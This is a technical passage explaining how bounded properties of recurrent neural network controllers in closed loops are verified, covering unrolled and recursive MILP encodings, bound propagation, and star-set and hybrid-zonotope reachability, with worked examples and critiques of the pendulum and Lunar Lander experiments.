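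Clipping negative observations would matter in practice because they often indicate a problem. In the running example, starting from s_0 = 2, the state is negative from step 3 on. The agent enters step 3 with s_3 = −0.5 and a memory of 1, so its next action is ReLU(0.5 − 0.5) = 0 and the state stays at −0.5. An unrolling that clipped the observation would compute an action of 0.5 and a next state of −0.75, and so would wrongly reject the true property s > −0.6 after four steps. In the pendulum experiment, a negative angle means that the pendulum has tipped to the left, which is the failure the researchers were looking for.

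### Closing the loop with Algorithm 1

An unrolled network turns a list of observations into one action. But each observation depends on the actions before it, so the verifier also has to connect the network to the environment. The study's Algorithm 1 does this with a growing list of constraints that describes every possible run so far. For the property "C after k steps", the algorithm works as follows.

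1. Start with the constraints that define the initial states.
2. For each step n from 0 to k − 1, add constraints for the observation of s_n, for the unrolled network that turns all observations so far into the action a_n, and for the transition to s_(n+1).
3. Add the negation of C at s_k and call the solver. Return "true" if there is no solution and "false" if there is one.

The unrolled network grows by one observation at each step, so a check over k steps contains k different networks. Here is the list for "s ≥ 0 after three steps" in the running example, beginning with 1 ≤ s_0 ≤ 2. The letters p, q and r stand for memory values inside the unrolled networks.

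| Step | Network | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a_0 = ReLU(s_0) | s_1 = s_0 − 0.5 a_0 |
| 1 | p = ReLU(s_0), a_1 = ReLU(0.5 p + s_1) | s_2 = s_1 − 0.5 a_1 |
| 2 | q = ReLU(s_0), r = ReLU(0.5 q + s_1), a_2 = ReLU(0.5 r + s_2) | s_3 = s_2 − 0.5 a_2 |

The last constraint is s_3 < 0. One solution is s_0 = 2, with actions 2, 2 and 1 and states 2, 1, 0 and −0.5. Algorithm 1 returns "false", and the solution is a counterexample that anyone can replay by hand. (The solver would really receive s_3 ≤ 0, which makes no difference here because s_3 is never zero.)

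The three networks contain six ReLUs but only three different values, since p and q both equal a_0, and r equals a_1.

### Checking "until"

For "C1 until C2 within k steps", Algorithm 1 follows only the runs that have not yet reached C2. At each step n from 0 to k, it does the following:

1. Add the constraint that C2 fails at s_n. If the list now has no solution, every run has reached C2, so return "true".
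2. Check whether C1 can fail at s_n as well. If so, return "false".
3. Otherwise, add the observation, network and transition for the next step.

If the loop ends without an answer, some run has gone k steps without reaching C2, and the algorithm returns "false".

For the requirement "s > 0 until s ≤ 0, within two steps", the state is positive in every run at steps 0 and 1, so C2 fails while C1 holds and the loop continues. At step 2 the state is 0 in every run, so the constraint s_2 > 0 has no solution and the answer is "true". If the requirement were "s ≥ 0.6 until s ≤ 0, within two steps", the answer would be "false" at step 1, because a run that starts at 1 is then at 0.5, which is below 0.6 but still above 0.

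The printed algorithm gives both loops the same range, "n ← 0 until k", but they need different ones. The loop for "after k steps" has to stop before k, because k transitions are enough to reach s_k. With one more transition, a check of "s ≥ 0 after two steps" would test s_3 and reject a property that holds. The loop for "until" has to include k. Otherwise, in the first example above, the loop would end before step 2 and the algorithm would return "false".

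### Why the verdicts are correct

By Theorem 3 in the study, Algorithm 1 returns "true" exactly when the system satisfies the property. The proof relies on every run of the model being a solution of the constraints, and every solution being a run. This holds because the unrolled networks compute the agent's real actions, the MILP encoding of each network is exact, and the environment is linearly definable.

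For "C after k steps", the method is sound and complete because the constraints have a solution exactly when C fails at step k in some run. The solver always finishes, since there are only finitely many combinations of binary values to try.

For "until", suppose the algorithm returns "true" at step n. Every run then reaches C2 by step n, and the algorithm has checked at each earlier step that every run yet to reach C2 satisfies C1. So C1 holds in every run until C2 first holds. If the algorithm returns "false" inside the loop, it has found a run in which C1 fails before C2 holds, and that run violates "C1 until C2" whatever happens later.

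These guarantees cover exactly k steps of the model, so a "true" result for eight steps implies nothing about the ninth. Computing the result may also take a long time. Akintunde and colleagues state in slides for a 2019 workshop that the bounded problem is coNP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, as with feed-forward networks.

### The pendulum experiment

The researchers implemented the method in RNSVerify, a Python tool that passes its constraints to Gurobi. Imperial College London's *Software* page lists RNSVerify as an extension of NSVerify, the researchers' 2018 tool for agents without memory. When a property fails, RNSVerify prints the states and actions of a run that violates it.

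The 2019 study tested its method on Pendulum-v0, a standard task in which an agent tries to keep a pendulum upright. The agent used a recurrent network with 16 hidden units, trained by Q-learning, in which the network estimates the total future reward of each available action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent's only actions were −1 and 1, so it had to push the pendulum one way or the other at every step.

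The starting region contained every angle from 0 to π/64 (about 0.049) and every angular velocity from 0 to 0.3, so the pendulum began upright or slightly to the right, at rest or moving right. The property was θ > −ε after n steps, for n from 1 to 8 and ε equal to π/10, π/30, π/50 or π/70 (roughly 0.314, 0.105, 0.063 and 0.045).

Only a fall to the left violates this property, so an agent that pushed with 1 at every step would pass all 32 checks even if the pendulum fell to the right.

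The counterexample already mentioned, for three steps and ε = π/70, ends at an angle of −0.046 and a velocity of −0.472. In the exact equations, its three pushes of −1 give nearly the same result:

| Step | Angle | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.0075 | −0.150 |
| 2 | −0.0228 | −0.306 |
| 3 | −0.0464 | −0.473 |

This also shows that the 2019 model updates the angle with the new velocity, as does the task's source code reproduced in *OpenAI Pendulum-v0*. The 2018 paper is inconsistent on this point. The table uses the new velocity. With the old velocity, the third state would be (−0.0225, −0.456), which doesn't match the tool's result.

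Akintunde and colleagues conclude that the agent lets the pendulum fall when it should push back, and they suggest retraining the agent. The first push is excusable because the agent has to push one way or the other, but the second and third worsen the fall.

The 2019 study doesn't explain why the agent behaves like this, but its definitions suggest one possible cause. The task's rewards run from about −16.3 to 0, so a total of future rewards can't be positive, but the study's definitions put a ReLU on the output layer, which rules out negative estimates. If the trained agent had such an output layer and learned from the standard rewards, its closest possible estimates would often be zero for both actions. The usual argmax function breaks ties by choosing the first action, which here is a push of −1. A verifier would report the bad pushes whatever their cause, but the developers would still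 have to find that cause.

### What the run times show

The table gives Gurobi's solving times in seconds on a laptop processor with 4 GB of memory. Times for Input on Start are before the slash, and times for Input on Demand are after it. A dagger marks the cases in which pushing with −1 at every step, starting upright and at rest, would break the limit under the exact equations.

| Steps | ε = π/10 | ε = π/30 | ε = π/50 | ε = π/70 |
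|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 / 0.004 | 0.067 / 0.012 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.014 / 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.052 / 0.060 | 0.179 / 0.114 | 0.138 / 0.244 | 0.197 / 0.253 |
| 3 | 0.372 / 0.247 | 0.904 / 1.068 | 5.794 / 6.092 | 0.552 / 0.125 † |
| 4 | 2.578 / 2.176 | 7.222 / 5.359 | 0.378 / 0.182 † | 0.368 / 0.198 † |
| 5 | 20.57 / 10.04 | 31.07 / 0.293 † | 0.748 / 0.317 † | 0.663 / 0.294 † |
| 6 | 73.97 / 13.99 | 3.264 / 0.367 † | 31.07 / 0.357 † | 23.99 / 0.359 † |
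| 7 | 54.30 / 31.93 | 96.54 / 0.497 † | 116.8 / 0.488 † | 207.8 / 0.478 † |
| 8 | 693.2 / 0.689 † | 294.9 / 0.660 † | 239.8 / 0.696 † | 243.3 / 0.703 † |

The daggers are based on the run that combines the smallest starting values with the smallest push at every step. No run from the starting region can get further left, because at the angles in question a larger angle, velocity or push always leads to a larger next angle and velocity. In the 16 cases without a dagger, half the table, the property therefore holds in the exact equations whatever the agent does. Proving it in those cases is still a fair test of the tool, which doesn't use this argument, but doesn't show whether the agent is skilled.

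In the other 16 cases, the answer depends on the agent. The times for Input on Demand drop where the daggers begin, from 31.93 to 0.689 seconds in the first column, from 5.359 to 0.293 in the second and from 6.092 to 0.182 in the third. This is probably because the agent does keep pushing with −1, so violations exist in all these cases. The solver can stop once it finds one violating run, but to prove that there is none it has to rule out every combination of binary values.

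Input on Demand is not faster than Input on Start (IOS) in every case in the table, although the study states that it "performs better than IOS in all cases". It is slower in three cases at two steps and two at three steps, by at most 0.3 seconds, and it ties in two cases at one step. From four steps on, it is always faster. In the cases without a dagger it is about 1.2 to 5 times as fast, and in those with one it is up to about 1,000 times as fast, at eight steps and ε = π/10. Input on Demand thus seems to help mostly with finding violations quickly rather than with proving that none exist.

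### Why the constraint problem grows so fast

The researchers attribute the difference in speed to size, since Input on Start produces more variables and constraints. They also list how many variables each problem has:

| Steps | Input on Start | Input on Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 |
| 2 | 736 | 620 |
| 3 | 1,455 | 1,055 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 |
| 5 | 3,917 | 2,237 |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 |
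| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 |

Both columns grow as the cube of the number of steps. To see this, subtract each number from the next. For Input on Demand the differences are 347, 435, 535, 647 and so on. The differences between those are 88, 100, 112 and so on, and the differences between those are always 12. For Input on Start, the third differences are always 64. A sequence with constant, non-zero third differences is a cubic polynomial. (The constraint counts follow the same pattern, with third differences of 80 and 15, if one corrects a misprint. At two steps, the study gives Input on Start 736 constraints, the same as its number of variables, where the pattern requires 911.)

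This happens because Algorithm 1 encodes a new unrolled network at every step. In a network for m observations, the second observation passes through one carrying layer, the third through two and the last through m − 1, for a total of m(m − 1)/2 carried vectors. Together, the networks for 1 to n observations have (n − 1)n(n + 1)/6 carried vectors, or 84 for eight steps. With Input on Start, each vector has 16 entries, one for each hidden unit, so a third difference of 64 means four variables per entry.

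At the same rate, the 12 for Input on Demand implies that each observation has three entries, although only the angle and the velocity appear in the study's text. The third could be a constant 1 in place of a bias. Or the agent may have received the standard observation, which the Farama Foundation documents as the two coordinates of the pendulum's tip and the pendulum's angular velocity.

The counts also show that each carried number adds four variables and five constraints, the same as a hidden unit. A plain copy would need one variable and one equation, so RNSVerify appears to have used its general encoding for network nodes on the carrying nodes too. The counts alone aren't enough to tell whether that encoding also clipped the carried numbers.

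The hidden states are also duplicated. Eight steps produce eight hidden states with 128 entries in total, but the eight networks contain 36 copies of them, with 576 entries. Copies of the same hidden state must be equal because they are computed from the same observations, but each copy of an unstable ReLU has its own binary variable, so the solver has to derive that the copies agree.

If the pattern continued to 20 steps, Input on Start would need 114,862 variables and Input on Demand 33,542. Twenty steps is one second of the pendulum's motion at the 0.05-second time step in Google's (2020) version of the task.

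Akintunde and colleagues nevertheless write that the tool "scales well with the number of steps". The eight-step times for Input on Demand are all about 0.7 seconds, which seems to support them, but the property is probably violated in all of these cases. For π/10, where the property holds up to seven steps, the time rises from 0.06 seconds at two steps to 31.93 seconds at seven, a factor of more than 500. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) cites the same experiments as evidence of "scalability issues".

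Tests by other researchers support the less favourable reading. Jacoby and colleagues ran RNSVerify on a small speaker-recognition network with one hidden layer, the only kind its implementation supported. On a query of 180 time steps, it had not finished after 24 hours, while their own tool, which doesn't unroll the network, took 2.5 seconds. That query involved no environment, so one unrolled network should have been enough, and repeated encoding can't fully explain the delay. With an environment, the 2019 method becomes impractical after far fewer steps. On a simulated Moon lander with two recurrent layers of 32 units, Hosseini and colleagues found that it took more than two hours for five steps and exceeded their 10,000-second limit at six.

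## How can the check avoid unrolling the network?

The 2019 algorithm encodes a new, longer network at every step, and each of these networks recomputes the agent's memory from the first observation. In 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio removed this repetition by making the hidden state a variable of the MILP. The network at each step then takes the previous hidden state and the current observation as input, as the recurrent network does when it runs. They call the method recursive because the constraints for t steps are those for t − 1 steps plus one more block.

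### One block of constraints per step

For the agent that pushes s past zero, the list begins with 1 ≤ s_0 ≤ 2 and h_0 = 0. The action a_t equals h_(t+1), so it needs no separate variable.

| Block | Network | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h_1 = ReLU(0.5 h_0 + s_0) | s_1 = s_0 − 0.5 h_1 |
| 2 | h_2 = ReLU(0.5 h_1 + s_1) | s_2 = s_1 − 0.5 h_2 |
| 3 | h_3 = ReLU(0.5 h_2 + s_2) | s_3 = s_2 − 0.5 h_3 |

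To check "s ≥ 0 after three steps", the verifier adds s_3 < 0, and the solver can return the same counterexample as before, s_0 = 2. This list contains three ReLUs, while the unrolled version contained six. For k steps, the list contains k ReLUs and the unrolled version contains k(k + 1)/2, so twenty steps require 20 ReLUs instead of 210. The list also needs no nodes to carry observations forward, because each block reads its observation directly.

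Hosseini and colleagues show in their 2025 paper that if the constraints defining the system use m variables, the problem for t steps needs at most (t + 1)m variables. In the pendulum experiment, Akintunde and colleagues needed 273 variables for one step, where there is nothing to repeat. At 273 per step, eight steps would take about 2,200 variables instead of 4,970 with the better of the two unrollings, and twenty steps would take about 5,500 instead of 33,542.

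The method also handles several recurrent layers. Each layer has its own hidden state, and at each step it reads the output of the layer below and its own previous value. Hosseini and Lomuscio list this as an advantage over unrolling, along with the smaller MILP and the freedom to vary the number of steps, but their three-page paper includes no experiments. (Their printed algorithm also starts from the set C in the property instead of the initial states, so it would check the wrong runs. The 2025 version corrects this.)

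### Why the encoding is exact but can still be slow

The next state and the next memory depend only on the current state, the current memory and, in a non-deterministic environment, which permitted transition occurs. Any real run therefore satisfies every block. Conversely, in any solution of the constraints, block 1 forces h_1 to be the value the network computes and s_1 to be a state the environment allows, block 2 does the same for h_2 and s_2, and so on, so every solution is a real run. The method is therefore sound and complete for bounded properties of the model, as unrolling is.

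This works because the solver keeps all the blocks until the end. In the example, the constraints imply h_1 = s_0 and s_1 = 0.5 s_0, so the solver can't combine the memory from one run with the state from another.

A smaller problem can still be hard to solve, because each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases. An agent with 64 ReLUs may need 640 binary variables for ten steps, plus those for the environment. The recursive encoding removes the duplicated binary variables, but the worst case remains exponential in the number of steps.

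### Bound propagation through time

The 2025 paper adds an initial check that needs much less computation, so the verifier uses the MILP solver only as a fallback. Bound propagation computes lower and upper limits for each quantity from the limits of the quantities it depends on. Bound propagation through time applies this to the whole loop, starting with limits on the initial state and memory. It pushes these through one full step of the agent and the environment, records limits on the new state and memory, and repeats. If the final limits satisfy the requirement, the answer is "true". Otherwise it is "unknown", because the limits over-approximate the values the system can reach.

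The simplest version uses intervals. In the running example, s_0 and a_0 both lie in [1, 2], and s_1 = s_0 − 0.5 a_0. Interval arithmetic gives s_1 a lower bound of 0 by combining s_0 = 1 with a_0 = 2, and an upper bound of 1.5 by combining s_0 = 2 with a_0 = 1. Neither combination can occur, because a_0 always equals s_0, so the true range of s_1 is [0.5, 1].

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this dependency problem with 2x − x. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2], although the expression equals x and so stays in [0, 1]. The paper's tool, ReluVal, avoids the error by storing each quantity as a linear expression in the inputs for as long as it can. For the running example, it would store h_1 as s_0 and s_1 as 0.5 s_0, and find that s_2 is exactly 0. In the paper's tests, these expressions cut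 the overestimation by 85.67% compared with plain intervals.

An unstable ReLU can't be written as such an expression, because it outputs zero when its input is negative and the input itself when it is positive. ReluVal then uses numerical limits instead. Later methods enclose the ReLU between two straight lines, which keeps some of the dependence on the network's inputs.

The 2025 algorithm can use intervals or linear expressions within a step, but it passes only separate limits from one step to the next. The table compares plain intervals, linear expressions restarted at each step, and linear expressions in s_0 throughout. The third method is exact here.

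| Quantity | Intervals | Linear within each step | Linear throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_1 | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| Input of second ReLU | [0.5, 2.5] | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| s_2 | [−1.25, 1.25] | [−0.25, 0.25] | 0 |
| Input of third ReLU | [−1, 2.5] | [0.25, 1.25] | [0.5, 1] |
| s_3 | [−2.5, 1.25] | [−0.625, −0.125] | [−0.5, −0.25] |
| Input of fourth ReLU | [−2.5, 2.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0 |

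(The first section's interval calculation gave tighter limits for s_2 because it started from the exact range of s_1.)

A recurrent network can make the error grow at every step, because the loose limits on its memory feed into the next limits. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the rules

y_1 = ReLU(−x_1 + x_2), y_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2), z_t = ReLU(y_1 − y_2 + z_(t−1)),

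where z_0 = 0. Intervals put y_1 in [0, 1] and y_2 in [0, 2], so y_1 − y_2 could be as large as 1, and the upper limit on z rises by 1 at every step. It reaches 3 after three steps, too high to prove z ≤ 2. But y_1 is never larger than y_2, so z is always 0. The recursive MILP proves z ≤ 2 at any chosen step because it keeps the link between y_1 and y_2.

The final test in the printed algorithm needs a correction. For a requirement c · x ≤ d, where c is a list of coefficients, the algorithm checks the inequality once with every variable at its lower limit and once with every variable at its upper limit. That is safe only if the coefficients all have the same sign. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie in [0, 1] and the requirement is x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5. Both checks compute 0 and pass, yet x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 break the requirement. The correct test uses the upper limit of each variable with a positive coefficient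 and the lower limit of each variable with a negative one.

### Settling ReLUs before the solver starts

Limits too loose to prove the requirement can still simplify the MILP. Hosseini and colleagues use these limits to find the ReLUs that need no binary variable, a method they call adaptive splitting. In the running example, plain intervals are enough to show that the first two ReLUs are always active, meaning their inputs are never negative, so only the third needs a binary variable.

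For the three-step check, unrolling without any such simplification needs six binary variables. The recursive encoding needs three, or one with interval limits and none with linear expressions in s_0.

Tighter limits also help with the ReLUs that stay unstable. For example, suppose the requirement is s > −0.6 after three steps, which is true because s_3 is never below −0.5. The third ReLU has the input x = 0.5 s_0, which the intervals place between −1 and 2.5. A typical solver begins by letting the binary variable d take any value between 0 and 1. At s_0 = 2 the input is 1, and the relaxed constraints allow outputs up to 1.43 instead of exactly 1. They therefore allow s_3 to fall to −0.71, which is a false violation.

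The solver now branches, trying d = 0 and d = 1 separately. Setting d = 0 would require x ≤ 0, but x is at least 0.5. Setting d = 1 makes the output equal to x, so s_3 can't fall below −0.5. Neither branch contains a violation, so the solver has proved the requirement after three linear programs. If the limits had been −10 and 10, the relaxed output could have reached 5.5. In a larger problem, this slack would leave more apparent violations for the solver to rule out by branching.

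Tighter limits take longer to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals and solve linear programs only where a ReLU is still unstable. A linear program keeps the equations between s and h, so in the example it would find the third input's true range, [0.5, 1], and remove the last binary variable. When the researchers used linear programs from the start, the average preparation time per image rose from 3.44 to 7.66 seconds.

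*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) goes further by solving MILPs to compute the limits themselves. It describes plain intervals as fast but very weak, especially for deep networks. They are also weak for a closed loop over ten steps, because the limits pass through the network ten times.

Another option is to cut the range of inputs into pieces, as ReluVal does. In the running example, cutting [1, 2] at 1.25 and 1.5 makes the third ReLU active in each piece, even with plain intervals. The pieces are independent, so a computer can check them in parallel. But their number grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of ten inputs produces 1,024 pieces.

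### The Lunar Lander comparison

Hosseini and colleagues tested the three methods on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a craft between two flags. Wind makes the environment non-deterministic. The agent's network has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The agent observes the craft's position and angle and whether each leg touches the ground, but it doesn't observe any speeds, so it has a use for its memory, unlike the agent in the 2019 pendulum experiment.

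The craft's angle had to be within π/30, π/20 or π/10 of upright (6, 9 or 18 degrees) after exactly t steps, for t from 1 to 10. The combined method tries bound propagation first and, if that fails, solves the recursive MILP with adaptive splitting. The workstation had a 16-core processor and 256 GB of memory, and the time limit was 10,000 seconds. For each t, the table gives the shortest and longest times across the three angle limits, in seconds. An asterisk marks answers from bound propagation alone.

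| Steps | Unrolling | Recursive encoding | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 to 25 | 6 to 7 | At most 0.1* |
| 2 | 195 to 211 | 13 to 20 | 0.1* |
| 3 | 414 to 440 | 26 to 29 | 0.2* to 15 |
| 4 | 1,725 to 1,829 | 49 to 60 | 33 to 39 |
| 5 | 7,972 to 8,649 | 78 to 84 | 50 to 56 |
| 6 | Over the limit | 93 to 114 | 72 to 80 |
| 7 | Over the limit | 148 to 186 | 99 to 108 |
| 8 | Over the limit | 336 to 394 | 193 to 287 |
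| 9 | Over the limit | 767 to 947 | 235 to 476 |
| 10 | Over the limit | 1,392 to 2,241 | 396 to 553 |

The largest gain comes from dropping the unrolling. At five steps the recursive encoding is about 100 times as fast as the unrolled one, and the speedup grows with the number of steps, which is expected if repeated encoding is the main cause of the delay. The two implementations must also differ in other ways that probably add to the delay, because the recursive encoding is already three to four times as fast at one step, where there is nothing to repeat. The 2019 definitions cover only one recurrent layer and a deterministic environment, so the researchers must have extended the older method to run it on this task.

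Bound propagation and adaptive splitting add a smaller speed-up. Compared at the same angle limit, the paper's figures show a gain over the recursive encoding of 1.3 to 1.7 times from four to eight steps and 2.0 to 4.1 times at nine and ten. The paper describes the speed-up at larger numbers of steps as "around an order of magnitude", but the gain exceeds tenfold only where bound propagation settles the question by itself, which it never does beyond three steps.

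One of those early results looks wrong. At three steps, bound propagation alone proved the strictest limit, π/30 (6 degrees), but not the two looser ones. A craft within 6 degrees of upright is also within 9 and 18 degrees, and the computed bounds on the angle don't depend on which limit is being tested. Unless the three tests used different starting states, the same bounds should have proved all three limits. The paper may list the result under the wrong angle.

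Between five and ten steps, the recursive encoding doubles in size, but its solving time rises 18- to 28-fold. The combined method's solving time rises 8- to 11-fold over the same range. From nine to ten steps, the recursive encoding's time roughly doubles. If it kept doubling with each step, it would pass the 10,000-second limit at thirteen steps, and a fourfold speed-up would delay that by only two steps.

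### Searching with bounds instead of an MILP solver

Bound propagation can also replace the search. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) argue that MILP encodings don't scale to large networks. They build one graph of the whole closed loop over all time steps and propagate linear bounds through it. This preserves the links between states at different steps, as in the last column of the bounds table above.

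If the bounds are too loose to prove the requirement, their algorithm, CLIPPER, divides the problem. It can fix an unstable ReLU as active or inactive, or split the range of a state variable at some time step. Splitting the range also tightens the bounds on a nonlinear environment, since a straight line fits a curve better over a shorter range. The algorithm computes new bounds for each part, and graphics processors can handle many parts at once. The requirement holds if the algorithm proves it for every part, and one counterexample refutes it. The researchers report significant improvements over earlier tools.

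Their definition covers only controllers without memory, but a recurrent agent can be rewritten to fit it. As in the recursive encoding, the hidden state becomes part of the environment's state, and the network outputs the new hidden state along with the action. In the running example, the state becomes the pair (s, h), and the controller is the feed-forward function ReLU(0.5 h + s), whose output serves as both the action and the next h. The rewritten system behaves exactly like the original. However, a hidden state of 64 numbers would add 64 state variables, far more than the lander's own position, angle and speeds, and the bounds would have to stay tight for all of them.

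## How are reachable sets computed, forwards and backwards?

An MILP query covers one property and one set of starting states, so a user who changes the limit on the lander's angle from 6 degrees to 9 has to run the solver again. Set-based methods instead compute a description of all the states the system can reach, which the user can compare with any number of requirements. Software engineers have long used this kind of analysis. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that a concurrent program never enters a deadlock, in which its parts wait for one another forever.

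The earlier examples compute reachable sets forwards from the starting states. A backward reachable set contains the starting states that lead to a given target, such as the unsafe states. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) point out in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* that working backwards can find violations more efficiently when the unsafe states are rare or hard to reach from most starting states.

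### Recurrent networks outside a loop

The early set-based methods for recurrent networks dealt with classifiers, which assign each input sequence to a category. A classifier has no environment, and the property to verify is robustness, meaning that small changes to the inputs can't change the category.

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) bounds the network's output by linear functions of its inputs, working back from the last step. For an upper bound, it replaces each activation function with a straight line, above the curve if its output has a positive weight and below it if the weight is negative. This leaves a linear function of the last input and the previous hidden state. The method repeats this for each earlier hidden state until only the inputs remain. A binary search finds the largest change to the inputs for which the bounds still guarantee that the category stays the same.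 For LSTMs, 1,000 sequences of four inputs took about four hours on a server with 16 graphics processors, and sequences of 14 inputs took a day.

Star sets can be exact, whereas straight-line bounds always leave some slack. A star consists of a centre, a list of vectors and linear constraints on how much of each vector one may add to the centre. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the star of hidden states by W_h and the star of inputs by W_x, then combines the results with a Minkowski sum, which contains every sum of a point from one set and a point from the other. A ReLU whose input can have either sign splits a star in two, so n hidden units may produce 2^(Tn) stars of hidden states after T steps.

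On a small speaker-recognition network, the exact method was about 10 times as fast as the 2019 unrolling tool at 20 steps. It found that 12 of 25 input sequences were not robust, although the tool by Jacoby and colleagues had reported all 25 as robust. For some sequences, no star ever split, and the check took a few hundredths of a second. For the worst one, the number of stars grew by an average of about 62% per step, from 3 at five steps to 4,181 at twenty, and the twenty-step check took 378 seconds.

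### Why feedback is harder

In a closed loop, a loose bound on the agent's action loosens the bound on the next state, which the agent then observes and acts on. A classifier's input ranges are set by the user in advance, so a loose bound at one step doesn't widen the range of the next input.

The Minkowski sum causes another problem because it combines every hidden state with every input. This is correct when an attacker can change each input independently. In a closed loop, however, the hidden state and the input come from the same run, and storing them as separate sets loses the link between them. This loss caused the false alarm at step 2 of the running example.

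In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) avoid this loss by using sets called hybrid zonotopes to express every quantity in the loop in terms of the same underlying variables.

### What a hybrid zonotope is

A zonotope has a centre and a list of arrows, called generators. Each of its points is the centre plus some multiple, between −1 and 1, of every arrow. Two arrows in a plane give a parallelogram, and a third usually gives a hexagon. The shape is always symmetric about its centre. A constrained zonotope adds linear equations that the multiples must satisfy, which allows shapes without this symmetry, such as triangles. It is still convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

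Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid zonotopes*, added generators whose multiple must be exactly −1 or 1. Each choice of signs gives a constrained zonotope, so N of these binary generators can describe up to 2^N convex pieces, some of which may be empty. Formally, a hybrid zonotope is the set of all points

c + G_c ξ_c + G_b ξ_b, with A_c ξ_c + A_b ξ_b = b,

where c is the centre, the columns of G_c and G_b are the continuous and binary generators, every entry of ξ_c lies between −1 and 1, and every entry of ξ_b is −1 or 1. In the running example, the starting interval [1, 2] has centre 1.5 and one continuous generator, 0.5, so s_0 = 1.5 + 0.5ξ.

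The description grows much more slowly than the number of pieces. Thirteen binary generators can describe up to 8,192 pieces, more than the 4,181 stars that the exact star method had to store one by one.

### Adding a ReLU

Suppose that the input x of a ReLU lies between α < 0 and β > 0. The graph of the ReLU is then a bent line, made of a flat segment from α to 0 and a rising one from 0 to β. One way to write it is

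x = αv + βw, y = βw, v + v' = 1 − d, w + w' = d,

where v, v', w and w' lie between 0 and 1, and d is 0 or 1. If d = 1, then v = 0, and x and y are both βw, which covers the rising segment. If d = 0, then w = 0, so y = 0 and x = αv, which covers the flat one.

After rescaling, v, v', w and w' become multiples of continuous generators, and d becomes a multiple of a binary generator. The last two equations are constraints, and a third constraint sets x equal to the value the network feeds into the ReLU. Each unstable ReLU therefore adds four continuous generators, one binary generator and three constraints. Zhang and Xu give the same counts, as does *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) for feed-forward networks. The construction Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 needed six continuous generators and five constraints. A stable ReLU needs no additions, because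 a linear function can replace it.

The method needs bounds on each ReLU's input to determine which ReLUs are unstable. Computing exact bounds would require solving two MILPs per unit, so Zhang and Xu use CROWN, a bound-propagation method that runs on GPUs. Loose bounds may lead the method to treat a stable ReLU as unstable, which adds generators but leaves the set exact.

### State-pair sets

A state-pair set contains every pair (s_0, s_t) such that a run from s_0 reaches s_t after t steps. It records which starting states led to which final states, information that the forward set alone lacks.

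Zhang and Xu build the state-pair set by starting from a hybrid zonotope of possible starting states and following the network layer by layer. At each layer, they stack the layer's previous memory with the current output of the layer below. Both depend on the same multiples ξ, so the stacked set contains only pairs that occur together in some run. They multiply this set by the weights and apply the ReLUs. The output becomes the next state, which they stack with the starting state to get the state-pair set.

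In the running example, every ReLU is stable in the first three steps, and one ξ describes everything:

| Step t | State s_t | Memory h_t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 + 0.5ξ | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 + 0.25ξ | 1.5 + 0.5ξ |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 + 0.5ξ |
| 3 | −0.375 − 0.125ξ | 0.75 + 0.25ξ |

The terms in ξ cancel at step 2, so the method computes s_2 as exactly 0. The state-pair set at step 3 is the line segment from (1, −0.25) to (2, −0.5). The environment here is a linear function, not a recurrent network, but the same operations apply.

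Restricting the first entry of each pair and reading off the second gives a forward set. For example, starting states in [1, 1.2] lead to s_3 in [−0.3, −0.25]. Swapping the roles of the two entries gives a backward set.

To find the starting states with s_3 ≤ −0.4, take the target [−0.5, −0.4], since s_3 is never lower than −0.5. As a zonotope it is −0.45 + 0.05η, where η lies between −1 and 1. Setting this equal to s_3 gives one new constraint,

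−0.375 − 0.125ξ = −0.45 + 0.05η,

or η = 1.5 − 2.5ξ. For η to stay between −1 and 1, ξ must lie between 0.2 and 1, and s_0 = 1.5 + 0.5ξ then lies in [1.6, 2].

An MILP solver would return one counterexample, such as s_0 = 2. The backward set contains every counterexample, so a developer can see that restricting the initial state to values below 1.6 would solve the problem at this step.

For an agent without memory, one can also work backwards one step at a time, finding the states that lead to the target, then the states that lead to those. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for one such step. With a recurrent agent, a state alone doesn't determine the next one, so a chain of backward steps would also have to carry the memory. The state-pair set avoids this by linking s_t directly to a starting state at which the memory is known.

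### Trading exactness for speed

Each binary generator can double the number of pieces, so Zhang and Xu let the user set a limit N_b on how many ReLUs stay exact. For the others, d may take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the binary generator into a fifth continuous one and replaces the ReLU's bent line with the triangle around it. An MILP solver makes the same over-approximation when it drops the requirement that d be a whole number.

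The triangle has area −αβ/2. The method ranks the unstable ReLUs of all layers and time steps by this area and keeps the N_b ReLUs with the largest areas exact. A ReLU with limits −1 and 2 has area 1, while one with limits −0.1 and 4 has area 0.2, because it is nearly always active and its triangle is thin. Increasing N_b never enlarges the computed set, which is exact once N_b covers every unstable ReLU.

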